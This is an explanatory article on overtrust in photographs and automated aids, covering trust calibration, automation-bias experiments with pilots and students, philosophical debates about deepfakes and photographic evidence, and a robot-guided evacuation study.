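# Overtrust in images and in automation: experiments and incidents with people and AI agents

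## What overtrust means, and why images count as evidence

Overtrust means trusting a source, whether a person, a machine or a picture, more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers have studied overtrust in machines since automation spread through cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms. Philosophers of photography have asked why a photograph of a dented car persuades people when a sketch of the same dent would not.

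AI has linked overtrust in images with overtrust in automation. Image generators produce synthetic images, which no camera recorded. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, interpret photographs for people. A doctor or police officer may therefore trust a machine's reading of a picture too much. An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as approving a request, may act on a picture that no person looks at.

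### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on automation needs to distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means following what the source indicates. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow.

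Circumstances often keep people's reliance on automation from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no alternative. Reliance is therefore only indirect evidence of trust. This matters when interpreting experiments, because the behavior an experimenter observes, such as a button press or a choice of route, can conflict with the trust participants report afterwards.

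Trust is calibrated when it matches the source's actual reliability. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Near-total trust is well calibrated if the system is right 99 times in 100, but it is overtrust if the system is right only 60 times in 100.

A person's trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See call how finely trust tracks differences in capability "resolution". When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's performance produces only a small drop in trust. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver lacks specificity if their confidence in a navigation app is about right overall but they follow it just as readily down a forest track as through a city centre. So does a claims handler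 who has seen honest photographs for ten years and has not realised that image generators now exist.

People also base their trust on different things. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on several of these can be quite stable, but it tends to be fragile when based on only one. Lee and See found mixed evidence on whether people with a trusting disposition are more prone to overtrust. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the case at hand. If so, overtrust comes much more from a poor fit between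 a person and a source than from gullibility.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out terms for the behaviour that follows from too much or too little trust. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust tends to produce disuse. Lee and See give examples of each. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

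Besides use, misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, so that the operator is given whatever tasks are left. The term is useful because the person who follows a machine's bad instruction is the easiest to blame, though the design of the job may have made it almost impossible to check the instruction.

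Automation bias is the habit of following an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Experiments in flight simulators established it, and it produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the aid advised it, as when a driver follows a navigation app into a one-way street past a clearly visible no-entry sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not mark it. The *Royal Majesty* grounding was an omission error on a large scale. Pictures lead to both mistakes too. A shop refunds a vase because a photograph shows it in pieces, or a tenant signs a lease because none of the photographs showed damp.

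### What a camera adds

People came to trust automation because it performed well. Photographs have a good record too, but philosophers have mostly tried to explain a photograph's authority by how it is made.

The usual starting point for explaining why images count as evidence is a 1984 article by Kendall Walton. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) explains his view by comparing Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl's 1861 painting of Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty, with William Bambridge's 1865 photograph of her. On Walton's view, a person looking at the photograph literally sees Looty across time, much as a person with a telescope sees across space, while a person looking at the painting sees only Keyl's representation of her. This is because a photograph depends causally on the scene, whereas a painting depends on it through the painter's beliefs and intentions. If Looty had a torn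 ear, the photograph would show it whether or not Bambridge had noticed, but the painting would show it only if Keyl had noticed and chosen to include it.

Many philosophers find it odd to claim that anyone today is literally seeing a dog that died some 140 years ago, and Rini notes that Walton was not trying to make a point about knowledge. The causal contrast between photographs and paintings doesn't depend on that claim. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin argued in 2004 that the value of photographs lies in the information they carry. Dan Cavedon-Taylor argued that a painting gives knowledge the way testimony does, since the viewer depends on the painter's skill and honesty, while a photograph gives it the way perception does, since people believe what it shows unless they have a reason to doubt it. People also learn things from photographs that the photographer never knew, such as who was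 standing in the background, which gives his view some support.

In a Berlin museum, Rini saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, a place she had visited, and something about it looked wrong. A photograph confirmed this. Klenze had rearranged the temple and the city to get a better composition, and no real viewpoint matches the painting. Rini immediately trusted the photograph over the painting, and most people would do the same.

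Although a photograph is causally linked to what was in front of the lens, it can still be poor evidence for what someone claims it shows. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in print for photographs of fairies that two girls in Yorkshire had taken. Kodak technicians examined the negatives and agreed that they showed no signs of faking, though they declined to certify them. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had drawn the fairies on cardboard and posed them for the camera. The camera had accurately recorded cardboard figures, which Conan Doyle mistook for real fairies.

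### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini's main argument is that audio and video recordings support people's reliance on testimony, that is, on someone's word. She calls recordings an epistemic backstop. Most knowledge of public events comes from testimony, which works because people expect speakers to be sincere and competent, and because speakers who aren't get a reputation as liars or fools.

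Rini uses the term "acute correction" for cases where a recording exposes a false statement. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks a second effect, which she calls passive regulation, matters more. People who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be careful with the truth, whatever their character.

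People can overtrust even an accurate recording by assuming that it shows the whole event. Rini mentions the journalist Max Holland's theory about the Zapruder film, the home movie of the Kennedy assassination. According to Holland, the official investigators assumed that the film covered the whole shooting, when the first shot had come before Zapruder started his camera. They then tried to fit three shots into too short a time, and conspiracy theorists seized on the resulting contradictions.

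Deepfakes, synthetic or altered recordings that show people doing or saying things they did not, threaten this arrangement. Rini worries more that people will stop believing anything than that they will believe the fakes. She imagines a series of "backstop crises" in which a public figure claims a damning tape is fake and nobody can show otherwise. After enough of these, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever produced it. Recordings would then be another form of testimony, no longer able to correct what people say, and people would be less afraid of being caught on tape.

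Rini's best explanation for why decades of Photoshop haven't caused such a collapse is that people have been able to check still photographs against video. When a strange picture of a politician circulates, journalists look for footage of the same moment. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and pointed out that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody thought a person could fake two matching videos overnight.

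Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage differently. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He uses an account of information by Brian Skyrms, on which, roughly, a signal carries information to the extent that receiving it shifts the probabilities of the things it might indicate. A video of a bribe shifts them a great deal if such videos almost never exist without a bribe, and much less if anyone can make one. The cost of faking does the work here. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports his view that, once fakes are cheap and easy, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". (A probative image is one that bears on whether a claim is true.)

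*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) questions whether the loss is serious, answering Fallis with a richer model of signalling from the study of animal communication. It grants that deepfakes may raise the chance of false positives, where a video shows an event that never happened, but holds that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible.

### Whether the trust was ever in the camera

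A more radical reply is that Rini has misdescribed what people were trusting. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that a viewer of a news photograph relies on a social practice rather than on the photographer alone or optics alone. The practice has rules for taking, editing and publishing pictures, and penalties for people who break them. He takes the idea partly from Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing did not destroy trust in photography because in newsrooms and forensic laboratories manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished".

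The other half comes from Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, though not on any particular person's word. Goldberg calls this diffuse epistemic reliance. The idea applies equally well to an autopilot, a diagnostic program or a camera, so it is one of the few theories that cover both machines and pictures.

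Habgood-Coote's best examples are historical. Outdoor photographers in the nineteenth century routinely combined one negative of the ground with another of the sky, often reusing the same sky. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits with ghosts in them, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had made by photographing actors, pasting the heads of real Communards onto them and setting the figures against real streets. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to show the naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody fakes.

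Newspaper photographs became reliable later. Habgood-Coote, following the historian Andie Tucher, attributes the change to a new professional identity among journalists rather than to better cameras. By the late 1890s reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and press photographers followed them. Publications kept running composite pictures into the 1920s and 1930s, but by then doing so broke a rule. On this reading, deepfakes lower the standing of a practice that was always somewhat unreliable. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs an independent backstop, since people can check many fallible sources against one another.

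The history shows convincingly that norms can make a forgeable medium trustworthy, and that published photographs were weak evidence during the decades when those norms were missing. But it gives no reason to trust pictures from outside the professions. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but a customer who emails a picture of a broken plate isn't accountable to an editor or a professional body.

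Habgood-Coote also pointed out in 2023 that most deepfakes were crude, and that good ones took large image sets, considerable computing power and skilled impersonators. That defence is now weaker, at least for still images, which can be made from a typed request. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the generators available by October 2026. Users describe a scene or document in ordinary language, then correct its flaws over several turns of conversation. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent from one picture to the next. Some models draw on web searches, so they can show a fabricated event under a real street sign. The norms remain, but because fakes are easier to make, protection against them depends more on those norms.

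### How far a photograph should move belief

A little probability theory makes these disagreements easier to handle. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". To update a belief, state it as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and multiply:

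new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a customer reports that a parcel arrived damaged and attaches a photograph, as 80% of customers with real damage do. If faking such a photograph is hard, only 1% of customers without damage send one, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80. If faking is easy and 30% of them send one, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.7. A shop that began at even odds that the damage was real should end at 80 to 1 in the first case (a probability of 99%) and 2.7 to 1 in the second (73%).

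| | Faking is hard | Faking is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph appears if the damage is real | 80% | 80% |
| Photograph appears if there is no damage | 1% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 80 | about 2.7 |
| Belief after the photograph, starting from 50% | 99% | 73% |
| Belief after the photograph, starting from 10% | 90% | 23% |

The figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds generally. Out of 1,000 claims, half of them honest, the shop receives 400 true photographs whether faking is hard or easy. It also receives 5 false ones when faking is hard and 150 when it is easy. The true photographs look the same in both cases. A handler can't tell the ratio of true to false photographs from a single picture, because the ratio depends on everyone who might send one. A handler who still feels 99% sure when 73% is the right level of confidence is overtrusting the photograph by 26 percentage points.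 The result also depends heavily on the share of claims that are honest to begin with. In the last row of the table, where that share is small and faking is easy, a claim with a photograph is still more likely to be false than true.

The philosophers' positions translate fairly well into these terms. Fallis's point is that fakes that are easy to make raise the bottom number of the fraction. Habgood-Coote's is that optics never kept that number low by itself, and that professional shame and the threat of dismissal did much to keep it down. The formula also helps with the question of whether deepfakes make a difference in kind, as Rini thinks, or only in degree. Suppose a witness denies the damage, and this denial is five times as probable if there was none. If the witness and the photograph are independent and the odds start even, a photograph with a ratio of 80 still leaves the odds at 16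 to 1 in favour of damage. With a ratio of 2.7, the probability of damage falls to about 35%. So a change of degree can bring about Rini's change of role, because a recording can correct testimony only while its ratio is larger than the witness's.

Asking for more pictures helps less than people expect. Two independent photographs with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 each would together give about 7, enough to raise belief from 50% to 88%. But a forger who has already made one picture can make a second angle with almost no extra effort, so the second photograph adds close to nothing. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that agreement between generated images is weak corroboration when the images share reference pictures. The two videos that embarrassed the Trump campaign in 2016 were convincing because they were independent, which a handler can no longer assume.

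### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Experiments on alarms, medical software and people's ability to spot fakes report their results in signal detection terms, which suit any person or machine that has to decide, case by case, whether something is present.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags. A smoke alarm that sounds in 95 of 100 fires has a sensitivity of 95%, and the other five fires are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the judge leaves alone. An alarm that stays silent on 90 of 100 evenings of ordinary cooking has a specificity of 90%, and the other ten evenings are false alarms. An alarm's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. As a test for damage, the damage photograph had a sensitivity of 80% both before and after faking became easy, but its specificity fell from 99%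 to 70%.

Most detectors compute a graded score, and a designer picks the threshold above which the detector raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but sets off more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without making the detector better. A better detector gives real and harmless cases scores that overlap less. Researchers often call this separation d′ (pronounced "d-prime") or "sensitivity", a word that can also mean the share of real cases a detector catches. People have thresholds too. Someone who becomes more willing to answer "true" will accept more true statements and more false ones, and that alone doesn't show a change in their ability to tell them apart.

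False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rare. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 cases include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% will flag 99 of the dangerous cases and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe this as normal for warning systems, even those with very sensitive detectors and strict thresholds. Operators then respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they fault designers for choosing thresholds without considering how often the danger occurs.

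A detector's misses lead to omission errors when a person assumes that no alarm means no problem, and its false alarms lead to commission errors when a person acts on every alarm. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to doubt the detector, because they can see it being wrong. Overtrust is more likely where errors are rare or go undiscovered.

### When checking stops

With autopilots and photographs alike, checking takes time, and people cannot check everything. Fallis argues in *Seeing is not believing* that people need some sources they can "simply trust without a lot of verifying", and he counts video as the next best thing to being there. Lee and See argue similarly that, with machines and in organisations, trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Such trust is usually sensible, because if a source has been right the last thousand times, checking it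 again will almost certainly be wasted effort.

When people stop checking a source because it has usually been right, they also lose their way of noticing when it changes. Its reliability can then fall without a matching fall in trust. The cause of such a change differs between autopilots and photographs. An automated system typically goes wrong because of a fault, or because conditions have moved outside what its designers planned for, whether or not anyone has come to depend on it. A forger chooses a picture because others no longer check pictures, so forgeries work best where people have stopped checking.

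## Early experiments: a flight simulator and a robot guide in a building fire

In the late 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happens when people stop checking an automated aid. They gave people an aid that was nearly always right and instruments that were always right, then made the two disagree.

### The flight task

Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of this work, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. In one corner of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with their aircraft, which took most of their attention. In another, the aircraft crossed a map, and they had to press a button whenever it passed a red or blue marker. A third corner showed gauges, and they had to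 respond when one entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid in the fourth corner, which announced these events and recommended which button to press.

The experimenters told those students that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. For another six, it gave advice that the gauges or the map contradicted, which gave each student six chances to make a commission error.

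Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's discussion section lists the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the averages imply 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false recommendations (65%). Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

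| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with false advice | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid still helped overall. With it, each student gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the planted ones. If those rates held, the aid would no longer help overall once it was wrong about one time in five. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is rarely true in a cockpit.

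The students' opinions of the aid are harder to interpret. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its recommendations were right, but they estimated both figures at about 82%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its reliability. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds. For commission errors, the correlations with these beliefs were 0.59 and 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. How often students thought the aid had failed correlated negatively with errors, which seems to mean that students who noticed or suspected more failures made fewer mistakes. Skitka reads this result the opposite way, writing that the students who considered the aid most reliable erred least.

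### Pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots as well as undergraduates with no flying experience. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine when the alert system displayed a false fire message. While preparing for the flights, they had heard a reminder that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

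So the pilots knew the rule and broke it, and some may not have realised that they had. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The alert may have changed what they thought they saw, or they may never have looked and filled the gap when asked to explain the decision. Recollections collected after a flight cannot show which happened. In either case, an operator who sincerely reports having checked the instruments may not have done so.

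In the philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note that experienced pilots in the 1998 work were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. They also describe a 1992 simulation by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With an automated checklist, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a traditional one.

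### Accountability and a second crew member

Two obvious remedies, making people answer for their performance and giving them a colleague, had little effect. When Mosier and colleagues held some of the pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

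Skitka and her team had 144 students do a shorter version of the flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, to test the effect of working with a colleague. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false recommendations.

One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots were also busy with 75 two-digit multiplication problems each, a stand-in for navigation and radio duties. But a parallel NASA study with two-person crews of professional pilots also found automation bias, although it had no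 solo pilots for comparison. A second person is a poor check on an automated aid if both people rely on it.

The experiment also varied the instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference, and telling students that they must verify its recommendations produced no reliable improvement. Explaining what omission and commission errors are, and how people come to make them, reduced the number of false recommendations students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It did not reduce omission errors, because when the aid fails to announce an event, even a forewarned person has no message to be suspicious of.

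### A robot guide in a smoke-filled corridor

In the cockpit experiments, people took advice from a screen while safe at a desk or in a simulator. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot through what looked like a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each person to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article.

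While the door was closed, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

The main experiment had 26 participants. The robot first led 13 of them straight to the conference room and the other 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling there twice. All 26 followed it in the emergency, according to Alan Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Wagner, who co-wrote the study, notes that people escaping a building tend to leave by the door they entered, so participants who followed the robot were going against a habit as well as a sign. The result surprised the team because people in their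 earlier computer simulations had not trusted a robot that had already made mistakes.

The researchers then made the failures more blatant for another 16 people. In some cases the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, it directed some people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

Robinette's statement, quoted by Georgia Tech Research Institute, that all of the volunteers followed the robot is true only of the main experiment. He told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must therefore all have been among the 16 who saw the blatant failures, so the other 11 followed it. The groups of five or six people were too small to show which kind of failure mattered most.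 Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, so its behavior ten minutes earlier seems to have had little effect.

### Trust in the robot or in the experimenters

Following the robot was arguably reasonable. The smoke was in the corridor leading to the marked exit, and the robot pointed the other way. Someone who didn't know the building could sensibly suppose that an emergency robot had information about the fire that they didn't have. This reasoning justifies the choice of the 26 people in the main experiment, but it is much less convincing for anyone who headed for a dark room full of furniture.

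Readers of Bruce Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a post on the security technologist's blog, raised two further objections. One was that the students may have seen the robot as representing the experimenter who had told them to follow it, and so trusted the experimenter. The other was that leading someone to a meeting and leading them out of a fire are different jobs, and a robot labeled for emergencies might be bad at the first and good at the second. If participants reasoned this way, their trust had the specificity that Lee and See recommend, and the detour gave them little reason to withdraw it. The reader who raised this objection suggested staging two emergencies, with the robot failing in the first.

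Participants may also have doubted that the fire was real. Wagner reports that they rated the emergency low for realism, though their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, says that a convincing fake emergency is hard to create because people know they are in an experiment. Anyone who suspects that the fire is staged has good reason to play along with the robot, since that is presumably what the study is about.

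Wagner's slides describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students did not know that they were in an experiment and had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse to enter, 80% opened the door. In later interviews, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. No experimenter had vouched for the robot, but some people may have opened the door out of politeness rather than trust.

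In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Wagner and others exposed 112 people to an unexpected smoke alarm, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. These people were also taking part in a human–robot study when the alarm sounded, so they may have followed the robot because of the experimenter's authority.

Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) cites a much lower figure from outside this group. In a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues, only about 12% of evacuees followed a robot's guidance. Wagner also warns that researchers cannot assume people will behave in a real emergency as they do in the laboratory. The near-total obedience at Georgia Tech is therefore best read as showing how a person alone responds to a single robot that appears confident, in a building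 run by people they trust.

That is still a common situation outside laboratories. When an airline installs an alert system or a hospital buys diagnostic software, the people who use it reasonably take that as a sign that somebody tested it. This fits Goldberg's idea of diffuse reliance, in which people rely on everyone who designed and maintained an instrument. Trust in the experimenter may therefore be part of how people ordinarily trust machines, but that is no reason to expect the same obedience to a robot that nobody has vouched for.

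### Shortcut, excess trust or limited attention

Researchers explain these errors in three main ways. Mosier and Skitka treat automation bias as a mental shortcut that people take to save effort, since relying on an aid that is usually right is easier than checking five instruments. A rival explanation is that people overtrust the machine, believing it is more capable than it is, or more capable than they are. Georgia Tech's researchers leaned toward this explanation when they suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". The third explanation is that attention is limited. A person steering with a joystick cannot also study every gauge, so they stop watching whatever the automation seems to be handling.

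The attention and trust explanations overlap in an influential 2010 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Jovchevski and colleagues class it as an overtrust account because it describes automation bias and complacency (poor monitoring of automation) as caused by overtrust. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite it for the view that automation bias and complacency share mechanisms of attention and decision-making. The two positions are compatible if people rely on trust to judge which displays they can safely neglect, and a heavy workload makes them neglect those displays.

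In their pure forms, though, the explanations predict different things.

| If experimenters change this | Mental shortcut | Excess trust | Limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the contrary evidence in plain view | Errors mostly disappear | Errors persist | Errors mostly disappear |
| Remove all competing tasks | Errors persist | Errors persist | Errors mostly disappear |
| Make checking more laborious | Errors rise | Little change | Errors rise if other tasks are waiting |
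| Compare people with high and low opinions of the aid | Small difference | Large difference | Small difference |

Skitka used written scenarios to test the effect of putting the evidence in plain view. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, where zero would mean no preference for either. Students mostly followed the more reliable source. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, also showed no overall preference for the computer.

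Skitka concludes that people in the flight task failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then dismissing them. This counts against excess trust as the main cause, but the scenarios made good judgement unusually easy because they gave students the reliability of each source as a percentage and involved no flying. Real operators seldom know such percentages, and the students in the flight task guessed the aid's reliability wrong even after eight flights.

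The car and nuclear scenarios also revealed a cause that none of the three explanations covers. In the flight task, the aid nearly always recommended doing something, while the gauges often implied doing nothing. When Skitka varied whether the computer or the gauges called for action, students tended to side with whichever did. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference was strongest when doing nothing might release radiation. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a wish to act when there is danger, which could apply to a pilot who sees a fire warning and to a student who sees smoke in a corridor.

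A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which both recent papers discuss, found automation bias even among people doing a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. This suggests that limited attention is not a complete explanation. But the review also found that people overtrusted a system more often when its output was harder to verify, as the shortcut account predicts.

People's opinions of the aid predict their errors in some experiments and barely at all in others. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in 2000 that a belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors, although in the group's earlier work it had strongly predicted who would obey a computer against the evidence. Skitka and her colleagues attributed the difference to how much effort checking took. In the earlier work, all the relevant information was easy to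 see, so few people could err by failing to look, and those who still followed the computer mostly thought highly of it. When information was harder to get, errors depended more on how vigilant people were than on their belief in computers.

This suggests that the explanations apply to different errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues accordingly divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without checking contrary evidence within reach. In the strong form, they are aware of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as akin to negligence and the strong form as deference, which they think is worse in one respect because the operator has given up the judgement they were there to exercise. Their starkest example comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British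 Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

The paper also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. An operator who has no time to check has not shown a bias. The fault lies with whoever designed the job, and it is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse of automation.

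Most of the Georgia Tech participants probably showed the weak form. Wagner reports that they concentrated on the robot and that few of them noticed the exit sign. They also said they trusted the robot, so trust may be why they did not look around. Anyone who walked towards the blocked room had the contrary evidence in front of them and comes closer to the strong form.

Newer research has identified more causes but has not ranked them. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies of people working with AI, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that overtrust and limited attention are real but incomplete explanations. Users' knowledge of AI, their professional expertise and the difficulty of checking the output also matter. The system's explanations matter too, because those that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust.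 Putting more effort into checking made people less likely to accept bad recommendations, which best fits the shortcut account.

The review can't show which account is right, partly because it treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing. It also excluded conference papers, so it missed much of the research on people and machines, including the Georgia Tech study.

A direct test would have to establish whether people saw the contrary evidence before they acted. Asking them afterwards is unreliable, because some pilots remembered cues that were never there. Tracking their eyes is better, but people can glance at a gauge without taking in the reading. An experimenter could require people to type in the gauge's value before they respond to the aid. Errors that this prevented would have come from not reading the gauge, and any that remained would have come from deferring to the machine.

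## Photographs that prove nothing but make claims seem true

The faulty aid's messages in the flight simulator at least concerned the question the student had to answer, but a photograph can change people's answers without giving any evidence about the question. A picture of a thermometer does not show whether the liquid metal inside is magnesium, yet people are slightly more likely to believe a claim like that when they see such a picture beside it. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

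A nonprobative photograph has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is as likely to appear beside a false claim as beside a true one. Most of the experiments ensure this by pairing photographs with true and false claims equally often. A well-calibrated person would therefore ignore the photographs when judging the claims, and any shift in belief they cause is overtrust.

### The same photograph, alive and dead

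In the first experiment of *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed 92 psychology students in Wellington the names of 80 celebrities, one at a time, and gave them three seconds to respond to each. Half the names were fairly familiar and half were obscure. Half the names appeared with a photograph of the person at work, such as John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with microphones and a flag. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and another judged "This famous person is dead".

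The photographs made students more likely to answer "true" whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead, even though a photograph of someone giving a speech might seem to hint that the person is alive. The effect had a partial eta squared of 0.05, meaning the photographs accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in answers once the other factors in the design were set aside. In a repeat with 48 Canadian students, the figure was 0.19. The photographs had a clear effect on judgements of obscure names and no reliable effect on familiar ones, although the difference between the two effects was reliable only in the Canadian data.

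In signal detection terms, the photographs lowered the students' threshold for answering "true". They did not help students tell living celebrities from dead ones.

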